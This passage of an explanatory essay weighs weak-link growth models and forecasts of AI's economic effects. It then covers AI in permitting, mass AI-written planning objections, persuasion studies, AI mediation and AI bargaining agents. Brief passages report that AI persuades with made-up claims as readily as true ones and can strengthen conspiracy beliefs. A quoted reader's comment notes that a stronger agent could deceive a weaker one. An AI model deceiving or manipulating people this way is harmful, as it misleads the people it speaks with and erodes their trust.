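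A laboratory can improve a model within months. A company building a product on it must then make the product reliable enough for customers, and may discover where it fails only by using it in real conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take especially long where errors can kill people. Widespread adoption takes longer still, because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change how they work. In the classic example, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, once they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

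On this theory, a jump in a model's test scores is a poor guide to next year's economic output. The theory fits advanced AI less well than it fits chatbots, because an AI that could do everything a remote worker does could also write the software around a model, test the product and train the staff. Firms might need to reorganise less for such an AI than they did for electricity, because they already know how to employ remote workers. Customers, insurers and inspectors would still need time to decide how far to trust it.

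### What unlimited automation of some tasks is worth

In their preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model weak links and fit the model to American data. In the model, the economy combines many tasks into total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below one, which makes every task essential.

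A version with only two tasks shows how this limits the gains. Call the quantity of office work A and the quantity of physical work B. Total output Y is then given by:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + b × B^((σ−1)/σ)

The constants a and b reflect the importance of each task. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = a/A + b/B

Now let AI supply unlimited office work for nothing while the quantity of physical work stays the same. A becomes infinite, a/A falls to zero, and 1/Y shrinks to b/B. Output has risen, but it is still finite. In a competitive market, the share of total cost that goes to office work, s, equals the share of a/A in the right-hand side. Without a/A, only 1 − s of the original sum is left, so output rises by the factor 1/(1 − s). The same steps for any other σ below one give:

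new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by only about 2%. If the free tasks made up half of all costs, output would double, and if they made up nine tenths, it would rise tenfold. At this value of σ the rule is identical to Amdahl's law, with shares of cost instead of shares of time. Other values give very different answers:

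| σ | Free tasks are 2% of costs | One third | One half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | 512 times | 1 billion times |

The limit matters little when σ is close to one. At 0.99, free software alone would make the economy more than seven times as large, and at exactly one there is no limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They find a gain of a little under a fifth if AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a later version of their analysis, published in a journal that the blogger helps edit. In that version, cognitive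 work accounts for half of all inputs and the gain is 19%, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

Most of the gain from AI also comes from the first tenfold increase in office work. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and office work makes up a third of costs, ten times as much office work would raise output by 43%, while an unlimited amount would raise it by 50%. This calculation makes Amodei's point about marginal returns to intelligence precise. Any further gains have to come from the other two thirds of the economy.

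Two kinds of evidence support a low σ. Economists who estimate how easily machines can replace workers across a whole industry nearly always find an elasticity below one, and between 0.3 and 0.7 in the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite. In their model, this elasticity is an upper bound on σ. They also note that although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If people could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have bought so much more of it that its share would have held steady or grown.

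This is good evidence about the past, but the model applies it to a far larger change. Given time, people also find new ways to do without an expensive task, as when a video call replaces a business trip, so σ may be higher over decades than over a few years.

The formula also assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. But if AI took over all office work, the people who used to do it could do other work. If σ is 0.3 and office work accounts for a third of costs, output would rise by nearly 80%, rather than by a fifth, if these people and their equipment moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them. Few accountants could quickly become electricians or nurses, so the true gain would start near the lower figure and climb as people retrained. Governments could affect how fast it climbed through retraining schemes and licensing rules.

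### From automation to growth

A one-off gain is different from faster growth, so Jones and Tonetti also modelled how automation proceeds over time. In their model, firms use whichever is cheaper for each task, people or machines, so they switch to a machine when its cost falls to that of a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same, but savings grow afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. If a machine's productivity grows 3.6% a year faster than a worker's, then 20 years after the switch it does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

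Jones and Tonetti estimate that this gap has been 3.6 percentage points a year in US private business since 1950, and 9.5 points in the computer industry since 1987. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that does not come from using more workers and equipment. Better machines for tasks that were already automated would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have limited output.

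Their estimates depend on how fast firms automated. No official statistics record this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms actually automated half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They call the measurement heroic, and it is the least reliable part of the paper.

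To look ahead, they add research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, the research makes machines better, and firms then automate more tasks, including those in research itself. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do hold it back. They run the model once with the improvement rate of private business as a whole and once with that of the computer industry:

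| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as they do in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

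Since no economy can have infinite income, the result means that growth accelerates without limit until the model no longer describes a real economy. This acceleration happens only once machines can do the last tasks. If people always had to do 5% of tasks and machines did the rest at no cost, output would grow to about 3.6 times its former level. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which the economists assume is 0.5% a year.

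Whether machines eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years in the slower run, but it matters within a few decades in the faster one. Jones and Tonetti call the runs two extremes, and neither is a forecast. The faster one begins with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the average US rate since 1870, so it starts from an economy unlike today's. The slower one continues a trend from before AI systems could do most of a programmer's job.

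Even the slower run heads for very high growth in the distant future. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, long-run growth in income per person is:

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year, and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. They set Φ at 0.95, which gives growth of 19% a year. If Φ were 0.9, growth would be 9%, and if it were 1 or more, growth would explode. A small error in Φ could therefore change the far future completely, although the next few decades would look much the same.

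The figures have also changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti expected explosive growth only after 75 years. In May, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presented a fast run in which growth reached 13% a year, up from about 10% in the March draft. In each version, growth accelerates only gradually, even when AI improves very fast.

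### Intelligence saturation

Konrad Kording, who works on AI, and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy differently. Their Brookings Institution working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), puts every task that someone could do remotely into an intelligence sector and everything else into a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take, because somebody has to be there.

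They assume that AI can eventually replace people throughout the intelligence sector, that robots improve much more slowly, and that the two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one taken from studies of manufacturing. If physical production stays the same, adding more AI then raises output by less and less, which they call intelligence saturation. Their example is a school, which still needs teachers and classrooms even if it has perfect teaching materials. They cite the pandemic, when pupils in districts that taught online did significantly worse than others.

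In the model, people crowd into physical jobs as AI takes over remote work. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall because so many workers compete for the remaining jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. Kording and Marinescu suggest investing more in physical equipment to make workers in physical jobs more productive. Many people who expect to lose out would presumably ask politicians to slow AI down rather than wait for this investment, so an economic weak link could easily create a political one.

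The argument depends largely on how long physical production stays fixed. If AI designed cheap, capable robots, or factories to build them, it would directly expand the scarce input. Technology could also turn physical tasks into remote ones, as telemedicine already does for some doctor's visits. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge this and say that anyone who expects AI to keep raising output and wages in the long run should expect the two sectors to become much easier to substitute for each other.

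### Disputes over the assumptions

Dominic Coey accepts the account of past growth but doubts that it settles much about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that hardly anything in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that growth economists would have recognised its parts ten years earlier. He also points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas real firms would direct their research at the tasks that hold them back, because that research would be the most profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this point with a model in which, when tasks are complements, investment shifts towards those for which machines have the least data.

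However, directed research has limits. The historical figures already reflect a century of firms trying hard to automate their most expensive tasks. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government's prize races for them, even though the rewards were obvious from the start.

Coey's objection about self-improvement is harder to answer. The model treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that mainly speeds up research on AI. He also suggests that AI may change how productive research is, which the model holds constant. Digital workers, he adds, could increase the supply of labour, whose slow growth is the main drag in the model. He concedes that proposing these extensions is much easier than building them. Later theory gives him some support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites one model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks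 if automation advances fast enough.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that slow human labour can't hold back the economy if machines do all the necessary tasks, though he expects other limits, such as energy, to take its place. His main evidence is that the length of the software tasks an AI can complete has risen quickly, and he claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. That claim most needs proof, because a program can practise on a million computers at once, while a robot needs hardware that somebody has to build and repair.

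He also dismisses some of Jones's examples of tasks that people will still do for decades. He says that caring for a confused patient with dementia may resist automation, but that an industrial empire can expand without it. He may be right about industrial output. But for patients and their families, this care is one of the things more output was supposed to pay for, and a society of rich robot owners could still be short of carers.

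Cowen's own forecast has a related problem, because most of his examples treat AI as a very good tool for people who remain in charge of the work, such as a university committee that produces a report on using AI. If AI ran a whole firm, competitors with slow human committees would lose customers to it, at least in markets where the law let it compete. In February 2026, Cowen quoted the economist Philip Trammell on Marginal Revolution (2026), the blog Cowen co-writes. Trammell argues that automating the second half of a job should matter far more than automating the first, partly because a worker who has not written a piece of code takes longer to correct it. Cowen presented this as a reason to expect a slow take-off, but it is also a reason to expect that the early years will be a poor guide to the later ones.

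Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave the fullest argument for the other side in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. In standard growth theory, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and the extra people also have more ideas, which raises output further. This feedback is weak today because a richer society does not automatically have more people. But a richer society could build more AI workers, which would produce still more output and ideas.

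Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including bottlenecks in production, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Regulation was among the questions they left open. A government that restricted AI would forgo a great deal of growth, and its rivals might not follow. But governments have accepted large costs before to restrict technologies that frightened their citizens, as several did with nuclear power. The weak-link models leave out this kind of resistance, so their forecasts could be too high as well as too low.

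### Growth forecasts and poor countries

Forecasts for today's AI are lower still. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Fortune, 2026). Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 points over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7.

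In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how fast the economy would grow. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected about 4%.

| Who | Expected effect |
|---|---|
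| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.1–0.2 points a year on productivity growth |
| Cowen | 0.5 points a year on economic growth |
| Karger and colleagues, median | Growth of 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, experts, if AI progresses rapidly | Growth of about 4% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
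| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better AI models alone are therefore unlikely to settle this disagreement. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's warning that his own perspective is speculative and will probably turn out to be wrong in many respects.

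Growth is also an incomplete measure of how much AI improves people's lives. A medicine that gave people ten more healthy years might hardly change output per person, and Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Weak links also do not necessarily delay AI's harms. Jones points out in the published abstract of his essay that damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain, so someone who used AI to attack the financial system could do great damage long before most of the economic benefits arrived.

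All these growth models describe the United States or a similar economy, which has to invent most of what it adds. A poor country can copy what others already use and so grow much faster. When Patel pointed out that China grew by about 10% a year for decades, Cowen answered that it had started from around $200 per person. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped develop faster.

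After ten years, incomes would be about six times as high with 20% annual growth and 28% higher with 2.5%. Amodei presents the scenario as a goal and does not expect it to happen by default. It does not conflict with the weak-link models as directly as it appears to, because much of the growth would come from roads, power stations and medicines that richer countries already have. But this makes Cowen's example of clean water more troubling, because if poor countries could grow this fast with existing technology, something other than a lack of inventions has stopped most of them. Half of Amodei's 20% also depends on finance ministers and central bankers being willing to take an AI's advice and able to carry it out.

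## The case that AI could loosen political and administrative obstacles

AI could affect politics even if ministers ignored its advice. It could help officials process permits, change voters' minds, find wording that a divided group accepts, or negotiate payments between a developer and the neighbours. Any of these might shorten the political and administrative stages of a project, which sceptics expect to take as long as ever. But opponents of a project can use the same tools, and they already use them in planning disputes.

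### Permits and grid connections

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, such as a power line across public land, before approving it. The agency first asks the public what to study. Specialists then survey wildlife, water and historic sites, and staff turn the findings into a draft environmental impact statement. The public comments on the draft, the agency answers the comments and revises the draft, and an official makes the decision. Opponents can still sue if they think the agency overlooked something.

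AI can most obviously speed up the reading and writing involved in environmental reviews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, develops PermitAI, software for this work. In August 2025, the laboratory released a machine-readable collection of environmental reviews. *PermitAI Ushers in a New Era for Faster, Better Federal Permitting* (2025) describes the collection as the first single database of its kind in the more than 50-year history of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). An agency planning a second power line along a river could start from the findings of the first line's review.

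PNNL and OpenAI then tested whether AI coding agents could draft parts of impact statements. Their benchmark, DraftNEPABench, has 102 test cases drawn from the statements of 19 federal agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. TechInformed reports that the work involves reading technical reports of several hundred pages, checking them against other sources and writing structured text. PNNL (2026) called the results promising, and OpenAI estimated that such agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%.

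If a review takes four years and drafting fills two of them, saving 15% of the drafting time shortens the review by less than four months. Later models may well save more, but even instant drafting would leave two years of other work. Biologists have to wait for the breeding season to count nesting birds, and the public needs time to read the draft. AI could also help with some of this other work, for example by sorting comments or spotting a legal gap that would otherwise lead to a lawsuit. But a drafting benchmark doesn't measure whether agencies approve projects sooner.

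Connecting a wind farm to the grid involves a similar mix of desk work and waiting. The developer submits technical data, which the grid operator checks. Engineers simulate how the wind farm would affect power lines elsewhere, then work out which equipment needs upgrading and who should pay. If the bill is too high and the developer withdraws, the operator may have to recalculate the costs for others in the queue. A developer that accepts the terms still has to wait for any new lines and transformers to be built.

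AI could find errors in an application within minutes and make repeated simulations much cheaper. It could also warn developers about hopeless sites before they apply. But if AI made applications almost free to prepare, developers might submit many more speculative ones, and the queue could grow even if the operator handled each request faster.

### Objections for £45

In Britain, residents can buy an AI service to help them oppose a building project. Objector, which launched at the end of 2025, analyses a planning application and ranks possible objections by impact, according to Out-Law News. If it finds valid grounds, it charges £45 for a package of letters, reports, speeches and videos. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* mentions a rival that sells letters for £99. Objector's co-founder, Hannah George, says that it "levels the playing field" for residents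 who cannot afford planning consultants. Developers have long been able to hire such consultants, and they now also use AI for their own documents.

Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, cites the head of a land company who says a single scheme can now attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, explains that many people used to sign one letter, whereas AI makes it easy for each of them to send a slightly different one. A hundred poor arguments should carry little weight in a planning decision, but officials have to read them to find any good argument that could change it. Duck adds that elected councillors often respond to the number of objections, even when the content is weak.

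The letters are also getting longer. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that complaints to local authorities have grown from about two pages to around 20. Suppose 1,000 people object to a housing scheme and an official needs two minutes per page. Reading the letters would take about 67 hours at two pages each, but 667 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work, at 20 pages each. Councils get no extra money for this work. Officials also have to check the references, because some letters cite laws from other countries or court cases that never happened.

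In Estonia, long submissions that appeared to be AI-written delayed wind farm planning in the municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa. Officials had to answer hundreds of questions before proceeding, according to ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*. Madis Koit, who runs the municipality, said that if someone's goal is to derail a project, "then it is no longer a fair fight". This is one official's account, and some of the questions may have expressed real concerns. Still, it shows how text that takes little effort to produce can delay a project when officials must reply to it.

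US agencies are exposed to the same tactic when they propose new rules. Anyone may comment, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. An agency could use AI to group a million similar comments, but it would bear the legal risk if the software missed such an objection.

Officials have begun to respond to AI-written objections. English councils are testing a Google tool for processing planning applications, and Duck notes that the Financial Times presented it partly as an answer to such objections. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, tightened its guidance in September 2026. Haycock reports that people who use AI must now explain how they used it and take responsibility for accuracy, and that authorities that summarise submissions with AI must still supply the originals. In its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning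 Representations*, the Planning Advisory Service tells platforms to avoid repetition and invented case law, though a platform that profits from long letters has little reason to comply.

Word limits and standard forms, both mentioned in TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, would probably do more to reduce how much officials have to read. TechRadar points out that the effort of writing used to filter out frivolous complaints. That effort also stopped people with serious grievances who lacked the time or skill to write about them. A length limit would let these people keep using AI's help while protecting officials' time, but someone needs the authority to impose it.

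### Changing people's minds

Much current research on AI persuasion builds on an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then responded to their evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts would hardly affect them.

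Researchers have since tried the method on climate change, with weaker results. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, participants named their main reservation. The most common was that climate change has natural causes, followed by feeling overwhelmed and worrying about the cost of climate policies. Talking to an AI that answered these reservations weakened them substantially, while a standard message about the scientific consensus did not. The conversations also made people more willing to accept sacrifices and donate to a climate charity. But the effect on their general climate attitudes was small, and only 35–40% of the treatment effect remained after a month.

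*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* tested ChatGPT on committed sceptics in two experiments, with 949 and 333 people. The effects were again small. Support for climate policies rose modestly in the second experiment, but the drop in scepticism was inconsistent and did not last. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference.

Research on wind farms tests more directly whether AI could reduce resistance to a particular project. In *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms*, Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,405 people with negative beliefs about wind farms. After talking to ChatGPT, participants agreed less with false claims and supported wind policies more. Some of these effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than static information, which a council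 could print in a leaflet. Correcting errors also has a limited effect on residents whose objections don't rest on errors, such as someone who understands a turbine's benefits but doesn't want to see it from the kitchen window.

It may be easier for AI to help people who already care about the climate. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a personalised AI with web search among 1,201 people worried about the climate. The AI corrected more of their mistakes about which actions help, and made them more likely to plan effective ones. Reaching sceptics is harder because they often avoid climate news. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon got sceptics to engage more by having AI subtly reword headlines without making them less accurate.

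### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for their research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

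| Persuader | Average shift compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. AI also won over more of the participants who initially disagreed with the proposal, with 48% supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human groups.

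Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of such claims closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were.

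Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when their partner had made something up. These findings weaken the hope that AI will help the side with better evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) adds to this concern by showing that the technique used to weaken conspiracy beliefs in 2024 can also strengthen them.

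AI can affect behaviour as well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions and gave money to charity. In the experiment that tested AI against experts, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6.

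These effects had mostly disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on a new donation was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

### From opinions to policy

The experiments measured attitudes, signatures and small donations, so they can't show whether persuasion changes laws. A rough calculation suggests that single conversations would not be enough. In a country with 50 million adults, talking to one in five of them for 14 minutes would take 2.3 million hours of their time. If the opinion of each of those people moved by 1.9 points in the long run, the country's average opinion would move by less than 0.4 points. That might matter in a very close referendum, but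 it would not overturn a clear majority.

AI can provide those conversations at little cost, but voters still have to pay attention to them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited paid volunteers, and they acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained discussion is hard to reproduce outside the study. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up or fade after each conversation.

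Even a lasting change in opinion may not change policy. Most voters can favour a new power line without caring enough for it to affect their vote, while the residents along its route care about it intensely. Persuasion would be more useful where a few people decide, such as on a nine-member planning committee, but developers and objectors already try hardest to influence those people.

If both sides had equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, and the existing law would stay in force. But access may not be equal. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, but could also strengthen large companies and governments. AI developers could also gain power by deciding which positions people can use their models to promote, so a climate campaign that depended on AI persuasion would depend partly on those developers'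 rules.

### Finding wording that a group accepts

People who keep their different opinions can sometimes agree on a joint statement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator for this purpose in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how citizens can reach agreement through discussion. It works in several steps:

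1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system selects those with the broadest predicted support.
4. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members choose again.

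The project had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The human mediators were other participants, so a professional might have done better. The groups' opinions also moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the AI's statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

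A modest advantage in quality could still be valuable because AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, which no human facilitator could do (*Habermolt*, 2026). Participants' time is then the limit, since they still have to read drafts, respond and return for the next round. Habermolt therefore lets AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but people who did not follow the discussion may not feel obliged to accept its result.

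Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could endorse a statement without giving anything up, so the experiments did not test whether people would accept a binding decision that cost them money. In the block of flats whose owners cannot agree on a lift, everyone might sign a statement that all residents should be able to reach their homes easily. The ground-floor owners could mean it and still refuse to pay for the lift.

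*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), written by the method's developers, suggests a more limited use that fits such disputes better. The AI could also write down what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. The owners would then know that they disagree only about the bill and could vote or negotiate on that. This could shorten the argument considerably if much of it came from misunderstanding, but another procedure would still have to settle the conflict over money.

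Some philosophers object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Other critics point out that the designers decide what counts as a good outcome. For example, a wind company that paid for the mediation could ask residents what conditions the turbines should meet without ever asking whether they want turbines. An easier tactic for opponents is to stay away and then reject the statement because it doesn't represent them.

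### Letting AI agents negotiate

Compensation can win people's support for a project when persuasion and careful wording fail. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if negotiating cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice, they have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them, which creates what economists call transaction costs. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, proposed in 2025 that AI agents could reduce these costs almost to nothing.

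In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, each person has an AI agent that negotiates for them based on their preferences. The agent for a family whose child has asthma might charge diesel lorries a "clean air fee" for using the street, and a lorry's agent would decide within moments whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, all the agents would waive their fees. Krier also imagines a developer's agent negotiating with every homeowner near a proposed building.

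A deal is worth making for everyone when:

G > L + T

Suppose a building would bring its developer a gain (G) of 3 million and cost 200 households 10,000 each in lost views and noise, a total loss (L) of 2 million. If lawyers and meetings cost 6,000 per household, the transaction cost (T) is 1.2 million. That is more than the 1 million left after compensating the neighbours, so no deal is possible. If AI agents reduce the cost to 10 per household, T falls to 2,000, and the developer can compensate everyone and still have almost a million left.

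But easier negotiation doesn't stop people from demanding more than they would lose. If all 200 households must agree and each asks for 15,000, the deal fails again. Krier suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the club makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would put the deal at risk without raising the member's own payment. But if everyone has to agree, the common price must satisfy whoever asks for the most, so that household can gain by exaggerating. The club is also voluntary, so a homeowner who hopes to hold out for a large sum has good reason not to join.

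Krier proposes two further ways to make obstruction expensive. The first is a regular tax on the value owners claim for their property, so someone who demanded 10 million to allow a development would owe tax on 10 million. The second would require a group that blocked a project to compensate those who lose from its decision, such as people who would have rented the new flats. But a government would have to impose both remedies on homeowners who now benefit from objecting for free, and AI was supposed to make that kind of reform unnecessary.

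### Rights, courts and unequal agents

Before agents can negotiate, the law has to define what each person owns. Residents with a right to clean air can charge the lorry company for driving past, but they must pay it to stay away if it has a right to use the street. Krier accepts that this choice makes some people richer and others poorer, and that it can change the outcome of the negotiation, because a poor household may sell a right cheaply when it needs cash. He would start from existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics.

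Existing rights do not always suit his proposal. In England, a neighbour can object to a planning application, but the council decides, so the neighbour has influence but no veto to sell. Giving every neighbour a veto would create something to trade, but would make building harder if bargaining failed.

Krier still relies on the state, through its courts, to force the lorry company to pay if it breaks its agreement. He admits that nobody can force the state to keep its own promises, though he hopes that public records and automated audits would deter it from breaking them. He also excludes some matters from bargaining. Nobody should be able to buy permission to risk a pandemic, and he would settle some questions about a community's values by equal votes, so that richer people could not outbid their neighbours.

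Richer people could also buy better negotiating agents. Krier expects agents to become cheap and suggests vouchers for people who can't afford one. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, which hosts his essay, one reader objects that a more powerful agent could still deceive a weaker one. Another argues that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows how much a person cares. The flood of planning objections supports this point, because once everyone can send a 20-page letter, officials can no longer judge from its length how strongly the sender feels.

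Krier's example of a coalition shows how the same agents could block a project. He imagines 10,000 residents whose agents unite almost instantly against a factory and name a price for accepting its pollution. This would protect people in a poor district who today have little chance against a large company, but residents of a rich suburb could organise just as fast to stop a block of flats. Krier concedes that AI agents risk "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale" (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard") and leaves it to institutional designers to prevent this.

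There is more evidence that AI agents will trade with each other than that they can settle planning disputes. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically in digital markets, where users will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Obadia (2026) sets out a British research programme on agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people. Buying a product online is much easier than dividing the costs of a power line, because buyer and seller already know who owns what and either can refuse the deal.

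### Change or delay

Amodei expects AI by its nature to improve health, but he sees no strong reason to believe it will favour democracy and peace in the same way. People in a political conflict face opponents who have their own AI, while medical researchers don't. He worries most about propaganda and surveillance, which could help authoritarian governments more than their citizens. He thinks anyone who wants AI to support democracy will have to fight for it.

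Even when both sides have the same tools, delay is often easier than change. A project that needs ten separate approvals, each with a 95% chance of success, gets all ten about 60% of the time. If AI-assisted opponents reduce each chance to 90%, the project's overall chance falls to 35%. If AI-assisted applicants raise each chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to 90%. So AI could make a large difference in either direction, depending on who uses it better and what the rules require.

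Under current rules, AI in administration probably does more to delay change than to speed it up where officials must answer every submission. That would reverse if officials could limit the length of objections and answer similar ones together. AI persuasion could help either side, but is unlikely to change much unless one side has better access to voters or to AI. Mediation favours change when people agree on more than they realise, but is of little use against someone who benefits from having no agreement. Bargaining could do the most for projects that create large gains but hurt their neighbours, because it gives the neighbours a reason to agree. It would also need the biggest legal changes, which legislators would have to pass before any AI agent could make an offer.

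## The case that AI could go around political obstacles

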